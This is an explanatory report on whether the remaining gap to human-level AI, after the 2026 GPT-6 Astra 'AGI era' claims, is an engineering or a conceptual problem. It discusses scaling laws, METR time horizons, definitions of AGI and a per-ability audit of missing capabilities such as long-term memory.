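# Is the remaining gap to human-level AI an engineering problem or a conceptual one?

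## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches a capable adult across the range of human cognitive work. In September 2026 two prominent executives announced that it had arrived. Critics replied that present systems still lack abilities that any new employee has. If the critics are right, a gap remains. It is an engineering problem if laboratories can close it by connecting, enlarging and refining methods they already have, and a conceptual one if someone must first discover a new method or principle. The answer affects how soon human-level AI could come, and whether money and computing power are enough to achieve it.

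### How developers make a large language model

Most of the systems in dispute are large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that predict text and now often handle images and sound. A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, developers split enormous amounts of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have the network estimate how probable each possible next token is. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* falls. An automatic procedure then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the penalty. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns grammar and much of what people have written about the world, because both improve its predictions.

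Developers next train the network on examples of instructions followed well, and then use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, such as writing a proof or fixing a program. A grader scores the attempts, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make attempts like the better ones more likely. According to Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, OpenAI credits large-scale pretraining and reinforcement learning together for the abilities of GPT-6 Astra, which it released on September 3, 2026.

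A model's weights normally stop changing when it is released, and engineers then call them frozen. Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026) explains that ChatGPT does not update its core weights from what users type. Within one conversation, it can still use everything in its context window, the material it can take into account at one time.

Users rarely use a model without a harness, the software that connects it to tools, memory, sensors or other models. In Codex, OpenAI's harness for programming and other computer work, Astra can keep notes that remain available after its context window fills, and it can search earlier windows. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, labels this feature experimental. Improving the harness can therefore improve a system after release without changing the model's weights.

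### A new colleague's first month

Suppose a company that sells and services laboratory instruments hires someone. On her first morning she joins a call with three people, one of whom has a strong accent, and can tell from a hesitation that the engineer on the call is unsure of a delivery date. A coworker shares his screen and clicks through the ordering system. She interrupts to ask why he skipped a field, and he explains. Later he corrects her when she uses the wrong form for a hospital, and she does not make that mistake again. In the second week she opens a crate, turns a pump over in her hands, finds a cracked fitting and packs the pump up to go back. In the fourth week her manager falls ill and she takes over a dispute with a supplier, a task nobody had in mind when the company hired her.

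None of this is remarkable in a person. The table sets each ability beside the nearest measure that OpenAI published with Astra.

| What the colleague does | Nearest measure at the Astra launch | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Hears several people, with accents and tone of voice | None | Everything in this row |
| Watches a shared screen | ScreenSpot-Pro, finding the right item in a still screenshot: 92.7% | A moving screen that someone else controls, with talk over it |
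| Interrupts at a useful moment | None | Everything in this row |
| Takes a correction | No score, though OpenAI reports that Astra changes course mid-task without losing the original request | Whether the correction still holds in week four |
| Remembers | MRCR v2, picking the right one of eight look-alike items out of 512,000 to a million tokens: 96.3% | Skill that comes from practice, and lessons nobody wrote down |
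| Handles objects | None | Everything in this row |
| Takes on unforeseen work | ARC-AGI-3, working out unfamiliar interactive environments: 99.9% | Work that lasts for days, involves other people and has no clear score |

Other organisations do test speech and robots, but usually one ability at a time. The colleague uses her abilities together, listening while she watches and interrupting because of what she has just seen.

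The last row of the table deserves the most attention because it tests what people most often say machines cannot do, which is cope with the unfamiliar. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, says in OpenAI's announcement that Astra beat the human baseline for efficient use of actions on 96% of levels. OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8%. Some of the improvement may come from the harness. OpenAI ran Astra in its own harness, with two settings changed that it says do not target the test. Franzen points out that Nvidia had already reported 100% on the public part of ARC-AGI-3 in August by building an elaborate system around a model. The harness's contribution matters a good deal to the question here because building a better harness is a clear case of engineering.

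### How the definition changes the size of the gap

OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) instead use AGI to mean a system with the cognitive range and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

The charter's standard covers only "most" work, and an employer can arrange a job around a missing ability. If the new colleague forgot everything overnight but read a good set of notes each morning, she might still process more orders than anyone else in the office. A system like that could count as AGI under the charter, but it would fail Khoja and Hiscott's standard, which includes storing new long-term memories. They add that a whole system is arguably only as strong as its weakest ability.

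In some areas, though, the economic definition is harder to meet. Much paid work, such as nursing, building, cooking and repair, involves manual skill. Khoja and Hiscott's framework, which scores ten cognitive abilities, covers sight and hearing but not manual skill. The cracked pump therefore counts towards the gap only under the charter, while memory counts only under the cognitive definition.

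Choices like these move forecasts by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to the charter's wording on other grounds. She told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. She also questions OpenAI's alternative phrase, systems "generally smarter than humans", asking which humans they would be smarter than, and at what.

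The question is unclear partly because people use "AGI" for two different scales. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser distinguishes how general a system is from how intelligent it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first LLMs were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, cares about generality, so he dates AGI to those first models. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI before companies took up the term, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text than today's models do, so he doesn't call them general.

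"Human-level AI" most naturally means AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and this report uses "AGI" the same way unless a speaker defines it differently. The report also considers handling objects, because knowing what a cracked fitting will do under pressure is partly a matter of understanding.

### Who said that AGI had arrived, and what they meant

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, ended the press briefing on Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", but his other remarks were more guarded. He told reporters it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the era had begun, and reasonable to call Astra the first AGI if one wanted to. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) also reports his view that AGI came in bits and pieces, though he had once expected a single moment. He linked AGI to computer use, since Astra works through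 browsers, forms and spreadsheets on the screen, as a person does. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he was even vaguer about the date, saying that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold.

Franzen attributed the claim to the company. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, treats it as Brockman's personal opinion and writes that OpenAI is not officially calling Astra AGI. Horne's account fits the launch announcement better. Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes an exchange from The New Stack in which a reporter asked Brockman whether this was a formal declaration. Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it once had under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".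 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term" while allowing that it was "sort of" here.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, put it more bluntly on September 6, when he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived." His post congratulated OpenAI and mentioned the 100,000 or more Nvidia processors behind Astra, but did not define AGI. Eleven days earlier, he had told investors that AGI was already here "for many tasks" and that such milestones were "kind of senseless" beside the fact that AI now did productive and profitable work (Duprey, 2026, *Jensen Huang Declares “AGI Has Arrived”*). Huang has a commercial interest in such claims because Nvidia sells the processors, and TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* counts this as his second such announcement of the year.

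Both men were talking about useful work, and Brockman chiefly about work on a computer. That is closer to the charter's definition than to the cognitive one, and even by the charter's definition the launch evidence is incomplete. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a set of computer tasks, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* notes that one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work was missing. The ARC Prize Foundation praised Astra but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he would eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Neither Brockman nor Huang said that a system could do the colleague's whole month of work.

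### Two kinds of distance

Assuming a gap remains under the full-range definition, it is an engineering problem if known methods would close it, given enough effort, data and computing power, and a conceptual one if closing it requires a method or principle that nobody has yet. As a working test, the problem is an engineering one if someone can write a plan for closing the gap in which every step is already known to work.

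Hearing is one example of the gap. Khoja and Hiscott plan to train models with existing techniques on better recordings, with accents and emotional interjections labelled, and to shorten the delay before a reply. In 2025 a startup, Sesame AI, had voice models well ahead of those from the largest laboratories, which is some evidence that the shortfall is due more to neglect than to not knowing how to fix it. If they are right, this part of the gap is an engineering problem.

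Her memory is harder. A plan might be to put the system to work, record what happens, update the weights so that each lesson sticks and older skills survive, and repeat for months. But networks that learn new material tend to lose earlier abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Brockman would leave out the weight updates. He considers it a detail whether memory sits in the weights or in a scratchpad of written notes, and he told Stratechery that the scratchpad had gone "unreasonably far". Khoja and Hiscott call the reliance on long context windows a "capability contortion" that stops being practical over weeks or months. The plan test cannot settle this until someone says what the plan has to achieve. The fairest target is behaviour, such as whether she still uses the right hospital form in week four and has become better at the job. Notes are enough if they can deliver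 both.

The test is imperfect because steps that each work alone can fail together, and the colleague's month depends mostly on abilities working together. Training a larger model has worked before, but the claim that it will work again at ten times the size is a forecast. Calling the gap an engineering problem also doesn't mean it will close soon. Even with a complete plan, it may stay open for years if the data or computing power costs more than anyone will pay, while a single good idea could close a conceptual gap in months.

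### Three sizes of advance

New ideas also differ in size, so the choice between engineering and conceptual problems is too coarse. Khoja and Hiscott sort advances into three groups. Business-as-usual research improves methods already in use. A standard breakthrough is about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024, which OpenAI trained to write out their working at length before answering. A paradigm shift reshapes the field, as the pretrained transformer did. The transformer is the network design behind nearly all current LLMs, and pretraining it on general text replaced building a separate system for each task.

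These sizes fit the plan test fairly well. With business-as-usual research, the plan has no gaps. When a standard breakthrough is needed, the plan has one or two steps that people can name but cannot yet carry out. Before a paradigm shift there is no real plan, because nobody knows what the steps are. The middle category is blurred, as the example of reasoning models shows. Researchers already had reinforcement learning and knew that models answer better when they write out their working, but nobody had demonstrated that combining the two on a large scale would work so well. People can fairly call that demonstration either a discovery or good engineering.

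So two people may agree about every missing ability and still give different answers, because they draw the line at different places on this scale. Brockman told Stratechery that everything is an exponential when you zoom out, though you see paradigm shifts when you zoom in. He expects new ideas and treats them as part of ordinary progress. Someone who thinks the next idea is much larger than the last few, or that no one can predict when such ideas will come, will call the gap conceptual.

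## The case that only engineering remains

People who call the gap an engineering problem rarely claim that nobody will need another new idea. They claim that none of the missing ideas is large. Put as strongly as possible, their argument has three premises:

1. The main components of human-level AI exist, in the form of pretrained networks, reinforcement learning and harnesses.
2. More computing power, data and training improve these components predictably.
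3. The faults that remain yield to effort. When developers work on a particular weakness, it shrinks within months or a few years, and they don't have to discover a new principle first.

If all three premises are true, closing the gap takes only time, money and work. The third matters most, because scale could improve every ability a model already has, even a weak one, without adding one it lacks.

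### Who holds this view

Staff at Conjecture, a London AI safety company, gave the boldest version of the third premise in early 2023. They wrote that they knew of no obstacle to AGI that they expected to last more than six months once people worked on it. They argued that the supposed obstacles had been overcome one after another in the previous five years. Agents could play many games, models handled images and speech reliably, robots were learning, and AI beat people at nearly any task that someone could turn into a benchmark. They thought humanity was losing a race to AGI that it should never have started, and they wanted companies to slow down.

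Sam Altman was more optimistic. eWeek's *Sam Altman AGI Prediction Boldly Claims Machines Will Think Like Us* reports, from a 2024 interview, that he thought AGI was achievable by 2025 and that getting there was purely an engineering problem. In January 2025 he wrote on his blog that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, a statement that Al-Sibai, in *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Figured Out How to Build AGI*, called a fresh sales pitch. techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* repeats an exchange from a Forbes profile a year later, in which he first said that OpenAI had basically built AGI. A few days afterwards he conceded that it would take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", though probably not a big one. These sound like the standard breakthroughs on Khoja and Hiscott's scale. If so, by 2026 Altman no longer held the purely engineering view that eWeek had attributed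 to him.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has the most developed theory of why known methods should be enough. In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel asked him what companies were scaling now that reinforcement learning had joined pretraining. Amodei answered with a hypothesis he had written down in 2017, the "Big Blob of Compute". It holds that clever techniques matter very little, and he listed seven things that do matter: the amount of computing power, the quantity of data, the quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, two factors that keep the arithmetic numerically stable, and an objective that keeps rewarding improvement however good the model gets, such as next-token prediction or reaching a goal in reinforcement learning.

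Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is repeating the history of pretraining. GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, learned from a narrow collection of literary text and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to do things nobody had trained it for. For example, it could continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, though not very well. In reinforcement learning, companies started with contest mathematics, where scores rise by about the same amount each time training grows tenfold, and have since moved on to code and many other tasks. Amodei expects this broader training to help models with tasks they weren't trained on, as it did for GPT-2.

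He can't explain why a model needs trillions of words when a person doesn't. He called this a genuine puzzle, though he guessed that it probably doesn't matter. He put the chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%, and his hunch, at even odds, was that it would take one to three years. Apart from wars and other upheavals, his remaining doubt was about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. He also said he didn't believe AGI had basically arrived.

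Amodei told Patel that his hypothesis was basically the same as "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued from seventy years of AI research that search and learning, general methods that make use of growing computing power, end up beating methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, for example, programs that mostly searched very deeply beat those in which researchers had tried to encode what grandmasters understand. Many people cite the essay as an argument for scaling language models, but Sutton is not convinced by those models. Patel, who had interviewed him the year before, paraphrased his objection as being that a system with the real core of human learning would not need companies to build special practice environments to teach it Excel or a web browser. Sutton's essay supports favouring methods that improve with computing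 power, but it doesn't establish whether the current method is the right one to scale.

### One trained model or an assembled system

People use "engineering" to mean two different claims. One is that a larger and better-trained model will be enough for human-level AI. Amodei leans this way. He told Patel that pretraining, reinforcement learning and what a model picks up within its context window "may just be enough". He added that longer context windows require storing and serving more data, which he called an engineering problem rather than a research problem.

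The other claim is that developers must combine models, memory and tools into a system that can do more than any of its parts. In *AGI Requires Systems Engineering, Not Just Model Scaling*, vincirufus argues for this and says that brute-force scaling has reached diminishing returns. In this view, AGI needs a model surrounded by memory, managed context and deterministic workflows, which are program steps that run the same way every time.

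The two claims lead to different ways of fixing a weakness. Suppose the new colleague from the instrument company were a machine that kept forgetting which form a hospital needs. Someone who trusts training would train the next model on more office work with long histories, while someone who trusts assembly would add a database of corrections and have the system check it before sending any form. Adding the database takes an afternoon and works for that form, but somebody has to foresee each such problem.

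Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, combined the two in 2024. In "From GPT-4 to AGI", the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he divided progress into computing power, more efficient algorithms and "unhobbling", his word for removing practical limits on abilities a model already has. His simplest example is arithmetic. A person who had to answer a hard problem with the first thing that came to mind would usually fail, and until recently people used models that way. Letting the model write out its steps fixed much of the problem, and he estimated that this improved mathematics and reasoning as much as a more than tenfold increase in computing power would.

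He also had figures for assembly. On SWE-bench, a test of real software problems, GPT-4 alone solved about 2%, while a harness called Devin raised that to between 14% and 23%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found a similar improvement on its own tasks, from 5% for GPT-4 with only pretraining to 20% after its initial further training and nearly 40% with later training, tools and a better harness. The last figure combines the effects of training and assembly, so it doesn't show which mattered more, but it does show how much a model can improve without more pretraining.

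Since then the boundary has moved, because developers tend to train models to do what a harness used to do. Writing out the working began as a prompting trick, and developers then trained reasoning models to do it. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra needed only OpenAI's general-purpose harness to do about as well as Nvidia's elaborate system. These examples favour training over assembly, at least for abilities that a grader can score. Conversation is a harder test of assembly, because a system has to listen, watch and speak at once.

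### A scaling law, worked through

The best evidence for the second premise is a formula for loss, the average penalty a model incurs when it predicts text it has not seen in training. The usual form is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss per token, N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from finite data. Researchers find the constants E, A, B, a and b by training many models of different sizes and fitting the formula to the results.

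Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a fit in 2022 with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99. Most of the avoidable loss comes from the last term, which depends on the amount of data, so Gopher had too little data for its size. The team used roughly the same amount of computing power to train Chinchilla, a model with a quarter as many weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94, and the smaller model did better than Gopher across a wide range of tests.

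Now suppose a laboratory has ten times as much computing power. The computing power needed for training grows roughly with N times D, so the laboratory can multiply each by about 3.16. The predicted loss falls to 1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118, or about 1.86. Since the penalty for each token is −log *p*, the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token rises from about 14% to about 15.5%. This small gain is an average over every token in every kind of text. Most tokens are either easy or impossible to guess, so the improvement is concentrated in the rest.

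These constants are specific to one mixture of text, one way of splitting it into tokens and one generation of training methods. Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group, refitted the data in 2024 and estimated E at closer to 1.82. Better methods also change the constants, and in 2026 OpenAI's loss fell much faster than before, which standard scaling laws would not have predicted. The general shape of the curve has lasted longer than any particular set of constants.

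### From lower loss to abilities

Predictable loss supports the engineering view because it lets a laboratory plan. Before spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a large model, the laboratory can train small ones, fit a curve to their losses and estimate the large model's loss. Few unsolved scientific problems allow this kind of planning. The training text also includes proofs, arguments, programs and conversations, so a model has to learn something about all of them to keep improving its predictions.

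But average loss can hide whether a model has gained a rare ability. Suppose an ability affects one token in 10,000, such as the final step of a difficult proof. If a model's probability for the correct token at those places rose from 1% to 90%, its average loss would fall by only about 0.00045. The tenfold increase in computing power just described lowers loss by about 160 times as much. A laboratory watching the curve would not notice whether the ability had arrived, and loss could fall as expected without it.

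The formula also covers only the prediction of text similar to the training text. It has no term for anything that happens after training, so it can't show whether a correction given in week one will still hold in week four. It covers a cracked fitting on a pump only to the extent that people have written about cracked fittings.

An example from Aschenbrenner's essay shows both the trend's usefulness and its limits. The 2021 paper introducing MATH, a set of difficult school competition problems, reported that the best models solved about 5%. It said that merely enlarging models would be impractical and that the field would probably need new algorithms. Within about a year the best score had reached 50%, above the upper range of professional forecasts, and by 2024 it was over 90%. Aschenbrenner concludes that one should never bet against deep learning, and he is right that the pessimists were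 badly wrong about the date. Yet by his own account, much of the improvement in mathematics came from having models write out their working, so the paper was partly right about needing new algorithms. These turned out to be small and quick to find, which is good evidence for the third premise but weaker evidence for the idea that scale alone is enough.

### Two measures of the trend

Since loss is a poor guide to particular abilities, researchers also track performance on tests. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. A statistical model jointly estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's ability, so Epoch can compare models that never took the same tests. The units are arbitrary, and only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The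 Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra. At the usual pace, a five-point gain would take about four months, but the two models were released only about two months apart.

METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. A table on Wikiwand, a copy of Wikipedia, lists GPT-2's horizon as two seconds and GPT-4's as about four minutes. In January 2026 Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. By early March METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra called the guess much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

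METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. Citing The Information, Faisal (*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Cotra says it doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025.

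The trend in these task lengths is more reliable than the individual figures. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the test had few tasks that long. METR (2026) had just enlarged its task set to 228, but only 31 of those tasks would take a person eight hours or more. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the estimates to allow for uncertainty about how long people need. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times longer or shorter.

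Equal multiples of task length can also add different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 models and found that, for AI, difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each multiple, so this objection applies to some of the early growth but not to the recent doublings.

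A 50% success rate is also a low standard for an employee. The table on wikwiand lists Opus 4.6 with a horizon of 14 and a half hours at 50% in February, but just over an hour at 80%. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons with what OpenAI and Google report about AI use inside their own companies. METR horizons estimated from Epoch scores were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. These estimates are extrapolations, not METR's measurements, so Naam's criticism applies mainly to forecasters who extend the chart. Still, a colleague spends most of the day on real projects, which lack the tidy instructions and clear endings of test tasks.

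In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports a similar result from Epoch, which tested six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees. The two models in the title roughly tie on the index, yet GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. A single score for general capability evidently leaves out things an employer would care about.

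METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The likely reason is that reinforcement learning needs a grader. A program can check code or a proof within seconds, but it may take a year to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. Amodei had also expressed doubt about tasks that are hard to check, although he told Patel that he already saw substantial transfer to them from checkable tasks.

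The amount of effort available also matters for the third premise. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises an investigation by METR inside Anthropic. On an internal version of the Epoch index, Anthropic's progress from October 2025 to October 2026 was about twice as fast as in the previous twelve months, and METR thinks AI's own research work is probably most of the reason the faster pace has lasted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check the reasoning very far because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If the finding is right, faults that can be fixed with more effort will be fixed sooner, but it doesn't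 show whether more effort would also produce missing principles.

### The six-month claim, nearly four years on

Conjecture's claim is difficult to test as written. The six months begin only when people invest effort, so if an obstacle remains, a defender can always say that serious work on it has not started. Conjecture also asked readers who knew of major obstacles not to name them, for fear of helping the companies, so there is no agreed list to check.

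In June 2024, Aschenbrenner listed five ways in which models were still hobbled. The table compares them with the situation in late 2026.

| Limit in June 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| No long-term memory | Astra can keep notes, as an experimental feature |
| Unable to use a computer | Astra can use one, and scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 |
| Mostly answered without thinking first | Reasoning models work at length before they answer |
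| Only short exchanges | Models finish some tasks that take a person about a work week, though much less reliably on messy projects |
| Not adapted to the user or company | A harness can supply company documents, but a model with frozen weights does not gain skill from the job |

Effort has clearly produced progress, but seldom within six months. Amodei recalled that models scored perhaps 15% on the original OSWorld test when Anthropic first released computer use, about fifteen months before he spoke to Patel. They had since reached 65% to 70%, but he still named computer use as one of the things holding back deployment. The six-month claim fails in this case, where the effort, the starting date and the measure are all fairly clear.

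The engineering case is weaker on memory. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in January 2026, nineteen months after Aschenbrenner's list, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis said AI still needed better long-term memory, continual learning, the ability to learn from a few examples, and better reasoning and planning, among other things. Amodei, who is far more optimistic, still expected continual learning to take another year or two, with Anthropic already working on it. Brockman would reply that written notes can be used instead.

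A weaker version of the claim, which allows a few years instead of six months and counts medium-sized breakthroughs as effort, has held up much better. Models have improved at thinking before answering, using a computer and working for long stretches, about as the engineering view predicts. Aschenbrenner suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach models to plan and to correct their own mistakes, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model later that year. He was right about the method, though the amount of reinforcement learning did not stay small.

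For each of the three limits that gave way most, a program can quickly grade the model's attempts. Lasting memory and skill at a particular job can't be scored so quickly, because whether a lesson has stuck becomes clear only weeks later, in work that nobody planned as a test. So far the third premise has held best for faults that can be graded in training, and it remains unproven for the others.

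## The case that one or two advances remain

Lasting memory is the weakness that has improved least with effort, and many researchers who otherwise accept the engineering case make an exception for it. They think that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, is the right framework and that ordinary work will close most of the gaps, but they expect that human-level AI will also require one or two advances that nobody has made yet. Demis Hassabis holds this view, as do Khoja and Hiscott, who argue for it most explicitly by going through the missing abilities one at a time.

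### A score built from human intelligence tests

Their list comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which Khoja co-wrote with a group that included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, one of its best-known critics. To make the standard of a well-educated adult measurable, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities. Psychologists developed it by giving people many tests and looking for scores that rise and fall together, which suggests that the tests draw on a shared ability. The theory places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

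Hendrycks and colleagues score AI models on ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points, and count a total of 100% as AGI. They divide each ability's points among narrower skills. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has two points for deduction, four for induction (finding the rule behind some examples), two for working out what other people know or believe, one for planning and one for adaptation. In the adaptation test, a model must infer a hidden card-sorting rule when its only feedback is whether each guess was right. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and understanding other people, half marks for induction and nothing for adaptation, for a total of 7 out of 10. Across all ten abilities, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

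These numbers are graders' judgments. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and let anyone check a model against them with the best tests available, so two careful graders could reach different totals. The blog post *Continual Learning* notes that Hendrycks and colleagues give little detail about how they scored each ability.

### The audit, ability by ability

Khoja and Hiscott take the abilities in which GPT-5 fell well short and judge how large an advance each needs.

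| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 loses points | Advance needed, according to Khoja and Hiscott |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Some knowledge of culture | Not assessed |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | Nowhere | None |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | Nowhere | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Induction, adapting to feedback | Business as usual |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Keeping sounds, images and video in mind | Business as usual |
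| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything | Standard breakthrough |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Invented facts, some kinds of fluency | Business as usual |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Spatial reasoning, scanning, judging whether a scene is plausible | Business as usual |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, rhythm, music, part of natural conversation | Business as usual |
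| Speed | 3 | 3 | Reaction times, quick work with images and sound | Business as usual |
| Total | 27 | 57 | | |

For some rows, they rely on the trend in scores. On part of SPACE, Apple's test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% a year later, while people average 88.9%. On MindCube, which tests whether a model can keep track of where things are, GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 scored 59.7%. For other rows, they point to a company that already does better. GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, but Anthropic's models did this much less often, at close to human rates.

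They also suspect that one weakness accounts for several low scores. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual IQ test, leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as text descriptions instead of pictures. An engineer also found that enlarging some puzzles without changing their logic made models much worse at solving them. If models reason well but process images poorly, better vision would raise the reasoning score too.

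Long-term memory storage shows no upward trend, and no company is clearly ahead. Khoja and Hiscott still expect a standard breakthrough to be enough, because the leading laboratories are now working on the problem and have ideas that Amodei described in August 2025 as "very close to the ideas we have now".

GPT-5 was 43 points short of the full score, 10 of them in memory storage. If ordinary engineering recovered the other 33, the score would be 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss this case and say such a system would have a form of "amnesia" that severely limited what it could do. Khoja gives even odds that a company will publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and 80% odds by the end of 2030. Both forecasts therefore depend on someone solving at least half of the memory problem.

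Some of the "business as usual" verdicts are weakly supported. GPT-5 scored the same as GPT-4 on speed and on memory retrieval, despite more than two years of engineering between them. In vision, the best models did only slightly better than chance on IntPhys 2, a test of whether a video is physically plausible, yet Khoja and Hiscott expect general progress to fix this. They do not expect the same for memory storage, which was also at the bottom of the scale. This distinction is reasonable because frozen weights cannot store anything new, while nothing obvious stops a model from learning how objects fall. But that is an argument about how models work, and the scores do not settle it. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer, thinks physical understanding needs a more fundamental advance.

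### What a 2026 score might look like

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), which appeared in November, also uses their original scores. The 57% figure is therefore more than a year old and is for a model that several others have since surpassed.

The reasoning row is the easiest to update, because the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3 test skills close to those on which GPT-5 lost its three points. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores below 1% for both models. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports that Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's harness, which improved its memory, and 62.7% with ARC Prize's own. Even if it earned full marks for reasoning, one of the year's most striking advances would raise GPT-5's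 total only from 57% to 60%.

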